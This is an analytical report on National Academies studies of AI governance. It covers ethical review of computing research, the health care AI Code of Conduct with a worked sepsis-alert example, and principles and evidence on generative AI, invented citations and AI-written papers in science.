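Many computing researchers object that they cannot know how others will use their results. The National Academies committee itself describes the effects of new computing technology as often hard to predict and larger than anticipated. For example, a faster method of training neural networks could be used in a cancer scanner or a weapon, and its inventor has little basis for judging which is more likely.

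One reply is that researchers can record the conditions in which they tested a method, the people missing from its data, and the uses for which it is unsuitable, without having to predict a specific product. A developer who reads this record years later can avoid some mistakes, though it will not stop somebody who intends to do harm.

The Stanford trial also suggests that other people can see risks that the researchers miss. Bernstein and colleagues found that panel members raised new issues for 26 of the 35 small projects. The most common new issue was harm to particular groups of people, which they raised for 11 projects. The trial does not show whether these risks were real. To find out, somebody would have to return to the projects years later and compare the warnings with what happened.

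The objection is therefore strong for basic research with many possible uses, but much weaker for a project like the AI tutors, where the researchers already know who the users will be.

### Whether review becomes a formality

Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that for some researchers ethical review has become a "tick box" exercise to get through before the real work begins. They mainly discuss research on people, but the same could easily happen to reviews of social effects. In the early Stanford statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers changed the form so that applicants also had to explain how they would reduce the risk.

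A project could still pass ethical review with a fairly weak promise. One team was working on a noninvasive way to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer might use to monitor staff. After discussion, the panel accepted the researchers' promise to explain the system's privacy protections in all their papers, although a company that copies the sensor can ignore the explanation.

Some evidence suggests that discussion makes review more than paperwork. Everyone the panel had asked to respond said they would take part again voluntarily, while 37 percent of the others would do so only if required. The first group is very small, but its members did not resent having to do more work.

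Dawson and colleagues propose adding a review after the research, when people can examine what the researchers did. Stanford planned a yearly check through its grant reports, and the National Academies committee wanted both interim and final reports to cover ethical problems. These checks are probably the best protection against empty promises, if somebody reads the reports. A checklist at publication takes fewer resources but is much easier to complete without thinking.

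### What funders have required and dropped

Stanford's method needs at least two readers for every proposal, so a funder making 1,000 awards a year would need at least 2,000 readings. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme had a way to reduce this work. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, every applicant filled in an ethics checklist. In one part of the programme, staff then looked through the proposals that raised no immediate concern, while two or more outside experts screened the others. Serious cases got a fuller assessment. The National Academies committee seems to have overlooked this programme when it wrote that few if any systems of governance existed.

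Congress acted within months of the report. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, requires NSF to include ethical and societal considerations in its instructions for funding proposals, and gave the agency two years to make the change. Proposals may describe foreseeable risks to society and ways to reduce them, and the director of NSF decides how much weight these carry in awards. In late 2023, NSF asked the public how it should carry out the law. The law is close to what the committee wanted from funders, but the requirement could be demanding or little more than a formality, depending on how the director uses this discretion.

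The Computing Community Consortium (2023), which brings US computing researchers together to discuss the direction of their field, released a white paper on the report in January 2023. NSF has also funded research on preventing harm, including a programme on safe learning-enabled systems.

Political support for part of this agenda then declined. In April 2025, NSF announced it was cancelling grants that did not match its priorities, including some on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. Many of the National Academies committee's recommendations had included concern for diversity and inclusion. Harm to particular groups was also the risk that Stanford's panel most often added to researchers' own lists. Applicants may now be more reluctant to mention that risk, even when a funder asks them to discuss their work's effects on society.

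## Health care AI: from the 2019 report to the 2025 Code of Conduct

Hospitals already use AI in patient care, and the National Academy of Medicine has published three documents on how they should do so: a long review in 2019, a draft code of conduct in 2024 and the final code in May 2025. All three give the views of individual contributors, and none is a consensus study.

### The 2019 review

The National Academy of Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* first appeared in December 2019, and a new edition followed in 2022. Its editors were Michael Matheny, Sonoo Thadaney Israni, Mahnoor Ahmed and Danielle Whicher. HealthExec reported that it had 27 contributing authors and 245 pages.

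The summary urges caution. The editors thought that if hospitals adopted AI carelessly, users might become disillusioned and the field might enter another "AI winter", a period in which interest and funding collapse. Existing health disparities could also get worse. The risks the editors identified included misdiagnosis, overuse of resources, privacy breaches, job losses, and inattention among staff who rely too much on AI.

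*Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Matheny, Thadaney Israni and Whicher, 2022) closes with its main advice. Developers need data that represent the whole population to make tools more reliable and less biased. In the near term they should concentrate on tools that support clinicians, and hospitals should fit those tools into how staff already work. Regulation should be stricter for tools that pose more risk to patients, act with more autonomy or change after approval.

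This advice is still sound, partly because it is general. Neither it nor the two later documents give hospitals a way to decide whether a particular tool is good enough.

### The draft code and its funders

By 2024 there were many sets of principles for AI in medicine. The National Academy of Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Health, Health Care, and Biomedical Science* (2024) reviewed 60 publications, including four from international bodies. Most covered fairness and transparency, but there was less on involving the people affected, checking safety after a tool enters use, and limiting environmental damage. The paper's draft code was meant to fill these gaps.

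The National Institutes of Health, three foundations and Epic sponsored the draft. Epic sells electronic health record software to hospitals and makes the best-known sepsis alert. The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) lists the other four funders but not Epic, although the academy's *Health Care Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct* web page still lists the company among the project's supporters.

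Laura Adams, Elaine Fontaine, Sunita Krishnan and Matheny edited the final code. Its 21 authors include two people from Microsoft and one from the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Two of the three leaders of the author group work for Google and Royal Philips, which sell health technology. The authors disclosed their interests, but a consensus study committee would probably have had to exclude some of them or justify an exception. The authors' experience is useful, and companies may find it easier to accept a code they helped to write, but such a code is also less likely to contain a requirement that would stop them from selling a product.

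### Ten principles and six commitments

The ten principles describe what good health AI should be like. The author group changed three of them after public comment.

| Principle | Meaning | Change from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Developers and users give priority to people's needs and goals | None |
| Safe | They watch for harm and control it | Added "controls" to "vigilance" |
| Effective | Evidence shows that the tool improves health | None |
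| Equitable | Evidence shows steps towards fair development and access | None |
| Efficient | Better health takes fewer resources, without harming the environment | Replaced "reduced costs" and tightened the environmental test |
| Accessible | Everyone affected can take part at every stage | None |
| Transparent | People can understand the tool's parts, performance and results | None |
| Accountable | Somebody documents benefits and answers for harm | Added "clear controls" |
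| Secure | Tested procedures protect privacy and data | None |
| Adaptive | Information on results keeps flowing back, so that people can learn from it | None |

The six commitments are short rules for putting the principles into practice. They are based on an idea from complex systems theory that a few simple rules can change how a large system behaves if the people in it follow them.

| Commitment | What it requires |
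|---|---|
| Advance humanity | Make human health and connection the main aims |
| Ensure equity | Share benefits and risks fairly |
| Engage impacted individuals | Treat people as partners at every stage |
| Improve workforce well-being | Restore health workers' well-being and sense of purpose |
| Monitor performance | Track and openly share a tool's effects on health and safety |
| Innovate and learn | Design for wide use and keep improving practice |

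The commitments also changed little, apart from new names and the addition of "scalable design". The National Academy of Medicine reports that the vast majority of survey respondents found the draft relevant, clear and concise, but only about half thought it was enough to focus attention and action on the problems. The Academy doesn't give the number of respondents.

Sage Bionetworks, a research organisation, had asked for clearer definitions and more detail on vigilance, according to Synapse's *Top leaders in health and technology just developed an AI code* (2025). The author group responded to such requests mainly by adding a long chapter on what each group should do, and left most of the definitions alone. One of the new definitions is stricter. The draft allowed a "neutral" effect on the environment, but the final version allows no accompanying harm. Any tool running in a data centre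 would fail that test if it were taken literally.

### What each group should do

The National Academy of Medicine turned the commitments into suggestions with the help of expert working groups.

| Group | Main suggestions |
|---|---|
| Developers | Assess benefits and harms; disclose where, when and from whom the data came; help customers monitor, adjust and withdraw a tool |
| Health systems | Look for unequal effects, train staff, monitor tools locally and report harm |
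| Clinicians | Explain what their work requires, learn when they may be personally liable, and use their influence over purchases to demand disclosure |
| Payers | Raise or lower payments to encourage good practice, and insist on evidence that tools are safe and effective |
| Patients and advocates | Press for access to AI outputs about their care, a right to opt out, and representatives with real authority |
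| Federal agencies | Publish data on performance, and build the commitments into approval, payment and certification |

The working group on patient safety expected that clinicians would be unable to check AI output consistently as tools multiply. This agrees with the research on over-reliance in the Air Force teaming report. A hospital should therefore judge a tool by the tool's own error rate and not assume that a doctor will catch the mistakes. But the working group on health systems suggested "AI Timeouts", in which staff must stop and review an output. A timeout may help with a few high-risk decisions, but a nurse who had one for every alert would soon click through them without reviewing the output.

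The publication also says a hospital that uses AI to save doctors time may give them more patients to recover the cost, so their workload stays the same. The working group thought AI would disappoint as long as insurers pay for the quantity of care rather than its quality, which no developer or hospital can change alone.

### When the principles conflict

Meeting one principle sometimes means compromising another. The National Academy of Medicine's examples include consent to use medical records for training AI. Under an opt-in system, researchers use a patient's records only if the patient agrees. Under an opt-out system, they use them unless the patient objects. Opting in gives patients more control, but a meta-analysis by de Man and colleagues found average consent rates of 84 percent for opt-in and 96.8 percent for opt-out. When researchers explained both procedures, the rates were 21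 percent for opt-in and 95.6 percent for opt-out.

In a hospital with 10,000 patients, the last two figures would mean 2,100 or 9,560 records. The opt-in patients were also more likely to be male, well educated and well paid, so a model trained on their records might work worse for other patients. The author group proposes consulting the people affected, considering who benefits, and monitoring the model for bias. This process is reasonable, but two hospitals could follow it and choose opposite systems.

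Another example mixes up two meanings of "adaptive". The author group calls a tool that diagnoses diabetic eye disease adaptive because it learned from training data, and warns that its performance may change without users noticing. But most models do not keep learning after deployment, as the Air Force testing report noted. The code defines "adaptive" in terms of the flow of information about results, which should make accountability easier.

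### A sepsis alert from purchase to withdrawal

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill within days. Early antibiotics help, so many hospitals have bought software that calculates a risk score from a patient's records and alerts staff when the score is high. The example below uses an invented hospital to illustrate what the code's commitments might involve. It draws on published results for Epic's sepsis model where they exist.

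At the *purchase* stage, the hospital asks the vendor which patients the data came from, how the developers defined sepsis and how well the model performed. Vendors often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

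The hospital next *validates* the model on its own patients. Wong and colleagues did this at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), and found an AUC of only 0.63. At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the results for 38,455 hospital stays were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
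| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. About 95 percent of the patients without an alert did not have sepsis, only slightly more than the 93 percent among all patients.

Many of the correct alerts also gave doctors no new information. Only 183 were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one in every 38 alerts. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each alert, finding one such patient takes a little over three hours. That could be worth the time for a disease this dangerous. The more serious problems are the missed patients and the likelihood that staff who see so many false alarms will start to ignore all alerts.

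Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. The objection has some merit, because a different cut-off would catch more patients but also raise more false alarms. However, a new cut-off cannot change the AUC, which measures performance over all cut-offs.

Later studies help explain the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) that the model did little better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. The model had apparently been relying on signs of the doctors' suspicions, such as the tests they ordered. Lyons and colleagues (2023) found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that the model will work well at another,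 even a neighbouring one.

Epic revised the model in 2022. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. These changes address the main criticisms, but local training also gives each hospital a slightly different model. A published test of one hospital's version is therefore a weaker guide to how another's will perform, which makes local validation more important.

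Suppose our hospital decides in advance that the alert must catch at least half of sepsis cases before treatment begins, with no more than six alerts per case caught. The Michigan results would fail both requirements. The hospital retrains the model and tests it on records held out of training. Among 10,000 patients, 700 of whom have sepsis, the model gives 1,750 alerts and catches 420 cases. That is 60 percent of cases, with about four alerts per case caught.

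The hospital then checks groups of patients separately. The model catches 392 of 630 cases outside the cancer ward (62 percent) but only 28 of 70 inside it (40 percent), perhaps because chemotherapy alters the blood counts the model uses. The hospital runs the alert silently for a few months to confirm the results, then switches it on everywhere except the cancer ward.

Hospitals should measure what happens to patients as well as how accurately a model predicts, because a weak model may still help if staff respond well. In a randomised trial of 598 patients at one emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent warnings from Epic's model to both doctors and pharmacists. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under ordinary care, and the patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. A single-site trial of this size can't settle whether the model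 is worth using elsewhere.

*Monitoring* starts when the alert goes live. The hospital sees about 160 sepsis cases a quarter outside the cancer ward, so it expects the alert to catch about 99. Given chance variation, the count should usually fall between 87 and 111. One quarter it drops to 70 because the laboratory has changed how it labels a blood test, and the model now treats the result as missing.

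A successful alert can also make the model look worse. If a nurse responds quickly and the patient recovers, the patient may never meet the formal definition of sepsis, and the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. The hospital therefore also has to track deaths, time to antibiotics and how often staff dismiss alerts.

The National Academy of Medicine suggests that health systems consider special units for this work. It says other AI models could monitor the data for changes, but would need monitoring themselves. A large teaching hospital can probably manage this, but a small rural one may have no statistician. The Academy wants incentives and support for such hospitals but does not estimate the cost.

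At the *withdrawal* stage, the hospital switches the alert off and tells the staff immediately, because nurses who rely on it may take silence as a good sign. The hospital returns to its earlier screening method, reviews recent cases the alert missed, and informs the vendor. It may use the alert again after fixing the label and repeating the validation.

The commitments support each of these steps, but the hospital had to supply all the numbers itself: half of cases, six alerts, and the largest acceptable drop.

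### Whether a voluntary code is enough

The code is voluntary, and a hospital could claim to follow it while using a poor tool. Michigan's alert would not clearly violate "monitor performance" if the hospital measured and published the results. To be "effective", a tool must have been "proven to achieve the intended improvement", but the code doesn't say what counts as proof.

The National Academy of Medicine expects organisations to compare their own policies with the code rather than adopt it wholesale. The Academy's summary describes a "Tight-Loose-Tight" approach, in which leaders agree on goals, hospitals and companies find their own ways to meet them, and both are then held to the result through measurement and certification. The code is the first stage of this approach, meant to get regulators, insurers and accreditors to ask for the same things. That would help hospitals, since a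 small one cannot easily satisfy conflicting sets of rules.

Suitable thresholds depend on the setting, which is also why NIST left them out of its framework. A ward with one nurse for the night can tolerate fewer false alarms than an emergency department with a pharmacist ready to respond.

Still, the Code of Conduct could have required a threshold without choosing it. It could have asked every hospital to commit to publishing its minimum standard before switching on a high-risk tool, and to withdrawing the tool if it falls short. That commitment would work for any hospital and would be easy to check. As it stands, the final "tight" stage, the one that would protect patients, depends on what other organisations decide.

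### Uptake since May 2025

The evidence of adoption so far consists mostly of organisations saying that they agree with the code. At a webinar in June 2025, Andrew Bindman of Kaiser Permanente described how the health system tested a tool that writes clinical notes, as reported in Healthcare Innovation's *AI Code of Conduct Addresses Patient Engagement, Performance Monitoring* (2025). Clinicians had noticed uneven results with patients who spoke little English. Kaiser tested the tool specifically for these patients, found problems, paused its use with them and had the vendor correct it.

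This is a good example of monitoring that led to action. Bindman, who co-wrote the code, said that Kaiser had been using its own framework, which "upon reflection" matched the code quite well. The case therefore shows that a large health system can do what the code recommends, but not that the code caused it to do so. Bindman also said that the industry still needed to agree on what good monitoring looks like.

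The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which develops voluntary standards for medical devices, has gone further and regards the six commitments as a framework for aligning its work on standards and education, according to the National Law Review's *AAMI Aligns With National Academy of Medicine AI Code of Conduct*. This could matter more than a hospital's endorsement, because manufacturers design products to meet such standards. AAMI was also involved in developing the code, through a staff member who took part in its working groups.

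The most important development came in September 2025, when the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance covers governance, privacy, bias, staff training, monitoring and confidential reporting of safety problems. The National Academy of Medicine had planned to coordinate with the coalition and leave the technical instructions to it, so the academy's code could plausibly have influenced the guidance. But the two drew on the same earlier literature and some of the same people, and would have resembled each other anyway.

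The guidance is also voluntary. If the Joint Commission required it for accreditation, the code's supporters would have a much better answer to their critics, because accreditation is one of the main ways hospitals qualify for Medicare payments.

### Federal rules in 2026

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA listed alerts for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis as an example of software it regulates. By then, hospitals had been using Epic's model for years without FDA authorisation. In April 2024 the agency authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed it for some software that gives a clinician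 a single recommendation.

A separate rule from the health department's technology office required makers of certified health record software to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supply, including how developers trained and tested them. Hospitals need this information when they buy a tool such as a sepsis alert. In December 2025 the office proposed dropping these "model card" requirements as part of a wider plan to reduce regulation.

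Since May 2025, civil rights rules have required health care organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Medicare has told the private insurers in its Medicare Advantage programme to base coverage decisions on each patient's circumstances and not on a general algorithm alone. The National Academy of Medicine wanted Medicare to go further and prohibit insurers from using AI to deny claims in ways that harm patients.

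None of these rules requires a hospital to test a sepsis alert on its own patients before using it, or to publish the results. The code relied on federal agencies to write its commitments into their requirements, but the FDA's changes and the proposal on model cards move away from that approach. Accreditors, insurers and hospital buyers are now more likely than federal agencies to enforce those commitments. A hospital can already refuse to buy an alert unless the contract gives it the validation data, the right to publish its own results and a way to switch the alert off.

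## Statements on generative AI and scientific integrity

Scientists now use generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, at almost every stage of their work. *Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI* (Blau, Cerf and colleagues, 2024) sets out five principles for using it responsibly. The three-page editorial appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), the academy's journal.

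### Who wrote it and who paid

In the summer of 2023, Marcia McNutt (then president of the National Academy of Sciences), Kathleen Hall Jamieson (Annenberg Public Policy Center, University of Pennsylvania) and David Lane (Annenberg Foundation Trust at Sunnylands) invited about two dozen experts to discuss AI in research. The Trust hosts such meetings in California. According to *Overview and Context*, by Jamieson, Mazza and Kearney, the group met online for two days that November and in person for three days the following February. The organisers commissioned background papers on topics such as AI governance and how scientists had handled earlier technologies. One of the academy's endowments paid part of the cost.

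The editorial has less authority than a consensus study report. The conveners invited the participants, and the text gives the views of its 24 authors, not the position of the National Academies. The institution's press release, *Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity* (Korsen, 2024), attributes the recommendations to the authors throughout.

Three authors worked for Google or Microsoft, one was a director of Google's parent company, and another owned shares in several AI companies. The group still made inconvenient demands on AI developers, such as publishing details of their training data, though the editorial doesn't bind any company to meet them.

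### The five principles

Under *transparent disclosure and attribution*, scientists should report which AI tools and settings they used and distinguish the AI's contribution from their own. They should also credit earlier research that the AI drew on but did not cite. Developers should keep long-term archives of their models, because nobody can repeat an analysis that depended on a chatbot version the company has deleted.

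*Verification of AI-generated content and analyses* holds scientists accountable for the accuracy of any data, images or conclusions they take from AI. They must check these with suitable methods, disclose the evidence and test for bias.

*Documentation of AI-generated data* requires scientists to label artificial data so that nobody mistakes them for observations. For example, an astronomer who trains software on simulated galaxies should mark every simulated image in the published collection.

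*A focus on ethics and equity* covers privacy, consent, possible harm and fair access to AI, so it overlaps with the ethical review of research projects. It also includes a rule against using AI without careful human oversight in decisions about papers, careers or grants.

An individual scientist can do little about the last principle, *continuous monitoring, oversight, and public engagement*, which calls on scientists to work with government, industry and the public to study AI's effects on research.

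An editor could at least partly check whether a paper follows the first three principles, but the other two are much vaguer. In *Protecting Scientific Integrity in an Age of Generative AI*, co-author Horvitz (2024) called all five "aspirational", and the editorial includes no penalties for violating them.

### A paper drafted with a language model

Suppose a team wants to know whether night work is linked to high blood pressure. It has health records for 10,000 nurses on day shifts and 10,000 on night shifts. A language model writes the analysis script and drafts a literature review with 40 references.

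The script runs without errors, but it counts nurses with no blood pressure reading as healthy because the database stores missing readings as zero. This affects 1,000 day nurses and 3,000 night nurses. The script therefore reports high blood pressure in 18 percent of day nurses and 17.5 percent of night nurses, which makes night work look harmless. Among nurses with a reading, the rates are 20 percent on days (1,800 of 9,000) and 25 percent on nights (1,750 of 7,000).

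The team could find this mistake by counting the nurses remaining at each step, or by running the script on a small invented dataset with a known answer. It should then name the model and version in the paper and publish the corrected script, which other researchers can run even when the model is no longer available. *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* recommends keeping such scripts where others can audit them.

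If the team used AI to estimate the 4,000 missing readings, it would have to label each estimate. *Ten simple rules* would forbid such estimates, because it rules out using generative AI to create or modify primary data. The team also shouldn't paste the nurses' health records into a commercial chatbot without permission, and a model can write the script from a list of column names instead.

The literature review may take longer to check. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, invented about one in five of its citations, and nearly two-thirds were invented or inaccurate. At those rates, about eight of the 40 references would not exist and another 18 or so would contain errors. If it takes ten minutes to find each source and read the relevant passage, checking all 40 takes almost seven hours.

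*An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics* goes further than the PNAS principles by advising researchers to rewrite all AI-generated text themselves. Rewriting may improve their understanding, but it does not necessarily remove false references.

*Context‐Stratified Mendelian Randomization*, a paper on a statistical method, discloses that AI helped its authors develop the idea. An editor could hardly have discovered this from the manuscript, so disclosure of such uses of AI depends on authors' honesty.

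### Invented references

The best evidence on the problems these principles address comes from two audits led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. In both audits, software looked up the references in published papers and flagged those that appeared not to exist, and people then checked the results.

| | Biomedical papers (*The Lancet*, May 2026) | Science and engineering papers (PNAS, October 2026) |
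|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.47 million | 500,000 |
| References | More than 125 million | 21.6 million |
| Invented references found | 4,046, in 2,810 papers | 1,135, in 619 papers |
| Papers affected in 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Papers affected in early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 1 in 435 |

These figures come from *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026), which reproduces a university press release; *False citing* (Korea JoongAng Daily); and 林's interview with Topaz in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026).

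In the PNAS audit, two experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references and confirmed 85.8 percent as invented. At that rate, the total would fall to about 970. But the software checked only references with a digital object identifier, a permanent code for a publication, so it missed any invented reference without one. The true number could therefore be higher or lower. The increase over time is more reliable than the total because the researchers applied the same method to each year.

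The audits do not prove that AI caused the increase. Topaz told 林 that the timing fits the spread of language models, but that businesses selling ready-made papers also contributed, as did weak checks at journals.

In the PNAS audit, only 27 papers contained more than a third of the invented references. One false reference may be a careless mistake, but a paper with five or more needs a much closer look.

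The most serious cases are in medicine, where clinical guidelines rely on reviews of the evidence. R&D World reports that the *Lancet* audit found invented references in 79 systematic reviews and 28 clinical trial studies. Journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6 percent of the affected papers, and none of those corrections or retractions dealt with the invented references.

In July 2026, PNAS retracted a commentary it had published the previous September. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, explain that the commentary's authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of article numbers into formatted references and did not check the result. They may not have checked because the task seemed harmless. Most of the references could not be found in public databases. The authors had also used AI to make a figure, which the journal prohibits.

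### AI-written text and peer reviews

AI-assisted writing is far more common than invented references. A 2025 analysis in *Science Advances*, also cited by George, looked for sudden changes in word use across more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. It estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts, and nearly 40 percent in some fields. Another analysis, of more than a million papers and preprints, found signs of language model use in up to 22 percent of computer science papers, according to R&D World.

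This method works for large collections because some words became much more common after chatbots spread. It is much less reliable for a single paper, since people use those words too, so it can't show how many authors failed to disclose their use of AI. *Academ-AI* (Glynn, 2024) instead collects individual papers suspected of containing undeclared AI text, some with phrases such as "regenerate response" that were apparently copied from a chatbot by mistake. These cases show that some authors do not disclose their use of AI, but the collection misses those who were careful enough to remove the signs.

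If language models processed about one in seven biomedical abstracts in 2024, and only one in 277 papers had a detectable invented reference in early 2026, most authors who use AI must be checking their references or finding them without it.

There is less evidence on AI-written peer reviews. George says that Stanford researchers found a comparable trace of language models in reviews, but gives no figure. Word counts also can't show whether a reviewer used AI to correct their grammar or let it judge the paper, and only the second clearly breaks the rule on human oversight.

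Some journals' policies are stricter than the PNAS principles. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) prohibits reviewers for the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* from using AI at all. One reason is that uploading an unpublished manuscript to a chatbot breaks confidentiality. A private model would reduce that risk, but the journal says it cannot verify whether a reviewer is using one.

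### When AI produces the whole manuscript

The PNAS principles assume that a scientist runs the project and uses AI for parts of it. Newer systems can do nearly all of the work. A Japanese HeadTopics news item, *AI生成論文のIEEE Access投稿失敗と科学プロセスの変革*, describes two test submissions to the engineering journal *IEEE Access*. An experimenter produced the first by prompting language models for one section at a time, and the journal's automatic checks found invented references. For the second, a system called FARS chose an idea, ran experiments and wrote the paper within a day. The journal objected that most of the paper's references were preprints, which have not been peer reviewed. The paper's figures also contained meaningless labels.

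The journal rejected both papers, but this is weak evidence that journals can keep such work out, because the sample was only two papers and a better system could easily avoid most of these faults. None of the main objections showed whether the results were true.

Disclosure still works when authors are willing. For example, Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers, lists a philosophy journal that knowingly published a largely AI-written article. But readers learn less from a disclosure as AI use becomes universal. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* now requires every paper to state which AI tools the authors used and for what. These statements would be more useful if they also included what a person checked and how. Authors may need records of these checks anyway, because under recent guidance from the US Office of Research Integrity, investigators may have to reconstruct what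 an AI tool produced and what the researcher checked, according to PYMNTS's *HHS AI Research Misconduct Guidance*.

A more basic problem with human verification is time. If a system writes a paper a day and a careful check takes three days, one scientist can check only a third of its output. The scientist may also know too little to check it well. A researcher who has worked with nurses' records might wonder why so many night nurses appear healthy, but someone who did not choose the question or the data might not. The Air Force teaming report found that people become less attentive as a machine becomes more reliable. Topaz once checked every reference in a commentary he had polished with AI and still missed a false one, which the journal's editor caught.

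Software can check quickly and cheaply that a reference exists, and journals have little excuse for not doing this on every submission. Somebody still has to read the source to check that it supports the claim. Once authors use the same software to remove false references, however, editors may lose one of the clearest signs that nobody checked the rest of the paper.

The best protection is probably to require researchers to share their data and code, so that other scientists can test a result without relying on their account. Infobae's *Experto analiza cómo la IA permitirá a los científicos "hacer más"* (2026) reports that *Science* found that 69 percent of the 2,680 papers it examined from 2021 to 2024 shared their data. That is encouraging, but outsiders would struggle to verify the rest, and even shared data may be invented.

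### The proposed council and later work

Blau and colleagues expected guidance on AI to need regular updates. They proposed that the National Academies create a Strategic Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Science to monitor how scientists use AI, identify new threats and advise on good practice. They modelled it on the Academies' existing council on research integrity.

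There is no public sign that the National Academies have created the council. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026), a September 2026 summary of their AI work, mentions the 2024 group but no council. The older council held a 90-minute panel on AI and the norms of science in October 2025, according to the agenda for its *Meeting #14* (Strategic Council, 2025).

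The closest equivalent is a new committee, which the National Academies were still forming in September 2026. The *Standing Committee on Use of AI in Science* web page says the committee will hold public sessions and a small group of experts will write papers on reproducibility, authorship and peer review. One question for the committee is how to assign credit and responsibility when AI contributes to the results. This is close to the question of whole manuscripts, on which the National Academies have not yet taken a position. They are funding the committee themselves, so they don't need to wait for a sponsor. However, the plan doesn't mention the regularly updated guidance that the 2024 group wanted.

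In November 2026, the National Academies published a consensus report on correcting and retracting scientific papers. The Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* web page says journals should resolve most concerns within 25 weeks. Retractions take almost 2.4 years on average, according to UA.News' *National Academies call for faster research corrections and retractions*. Faster correction would limit the damage from invented references, but editors already have more manuscripts and complaints than they can easily handle.

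According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), the institution delayed that report's release by five days because some references gave the wrong first names for authors. The cited publications were real and relevant. Staff had added references while revising the report after peer review, and nobody had done a final check.

The National Academies then rechecked every citation and ran the text through an AI detector, which flagged nothing. The recheck was more useful, because AI detectors test for machine-written prose, not for errors such as a wrong author's name. The National Academies Press already requires disclosure when generative AI makes a "substantive contribution" to a publication, but disclosure would not have caught these errors either.

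## Sponsors, questions asked and risks covered, compared

Most National Academies committees on AI could not choose their own question, because a sponsor had helped to write it before the committee met. The 2024 editorial on generative AI addressed a question that its organisers chose themselves.

The table compares the studies described so far with two on deliberate misuse. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is a consensus study report on AI and biological threats. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, by Bliss, England and Vigna (2026), is a rapid expert consultation on computer attacks and defences.

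| Study | Sponsor or convener | Question | Intended user | Verdict on reliability | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care review (2019) | National Academy of Medicine | How can health care use AI well? | Developers, hospitals, regulators | Useful, but careless adoption could harm patients | Misdiagnosis, bias, privacy, inattentive staff |
| NIST workshops (2021, 2024) | NIST | What makes AI trustworthy, and how can organisations manage its risks? | NIST | None; speakers disagreed | Bias, poor performance in use, weak oversight |
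| Teaming (2022) | Air Force Research Laboratory | What research do human-AI teams need? | Military research managers | AI cannot handle most unfamiliar situations alone | Brittle models, inattention, misplaced trust |
| Computing research (2022) | National Science Foundation | How can researchers act responsibly? | Researchers, universities, funders, publishers | Not assessed | Social harm, privacy, environmental damage |
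| Air Force testing (2023) | Department of the Air Force | Can the Air Force test AI rigorously? | Air Force leaders and testers | The Air Force had no standard way to establish it | New conditions, untested updates, attacks |
| Generative AI in science (2024) | National Academy of Sciences and the Annenberg Foundation Trust at Sunnylands | How should scientists use it? | Scientists and AI developers | Scientists must check what it produces | False results, hidden use, bias |
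| Safety-critical machine learning (2025) | Open Philanthropy | What research would make it safe in physical systems? | Researchers in companies and universities | Current components fall short of safety standards | Physical harm |
| Health code (2025) | National Institutes of Health and three foundations, plus Epic for the draft | Which shared rules should health AI follow? | Developers, hospitals, insurers, agencies | Hospitals must keep checking each tool | Harm to patients, unfairness, privacy, workload |
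| Life sciences (2025) | Defense Department | How does AI change biological threats and defences? | White House and federal agencies | Not the main question | Misuse of biological tools |
| Cybersecurity (2026) | Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund | How does AI change computer attacks and defences? | People responsible for computer security | Not the main question | Misuse by attackers |

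### How the question set the limits

Sponsors mostly asked about the part of the problem they worked on. The Air Force wing that sponsored the teaming study works on human performance, and the resulting report was about operators. The Air Force's testers asked about test ranges and methods. NIST develops measurements, so much of its first workshop was about what could be measured.

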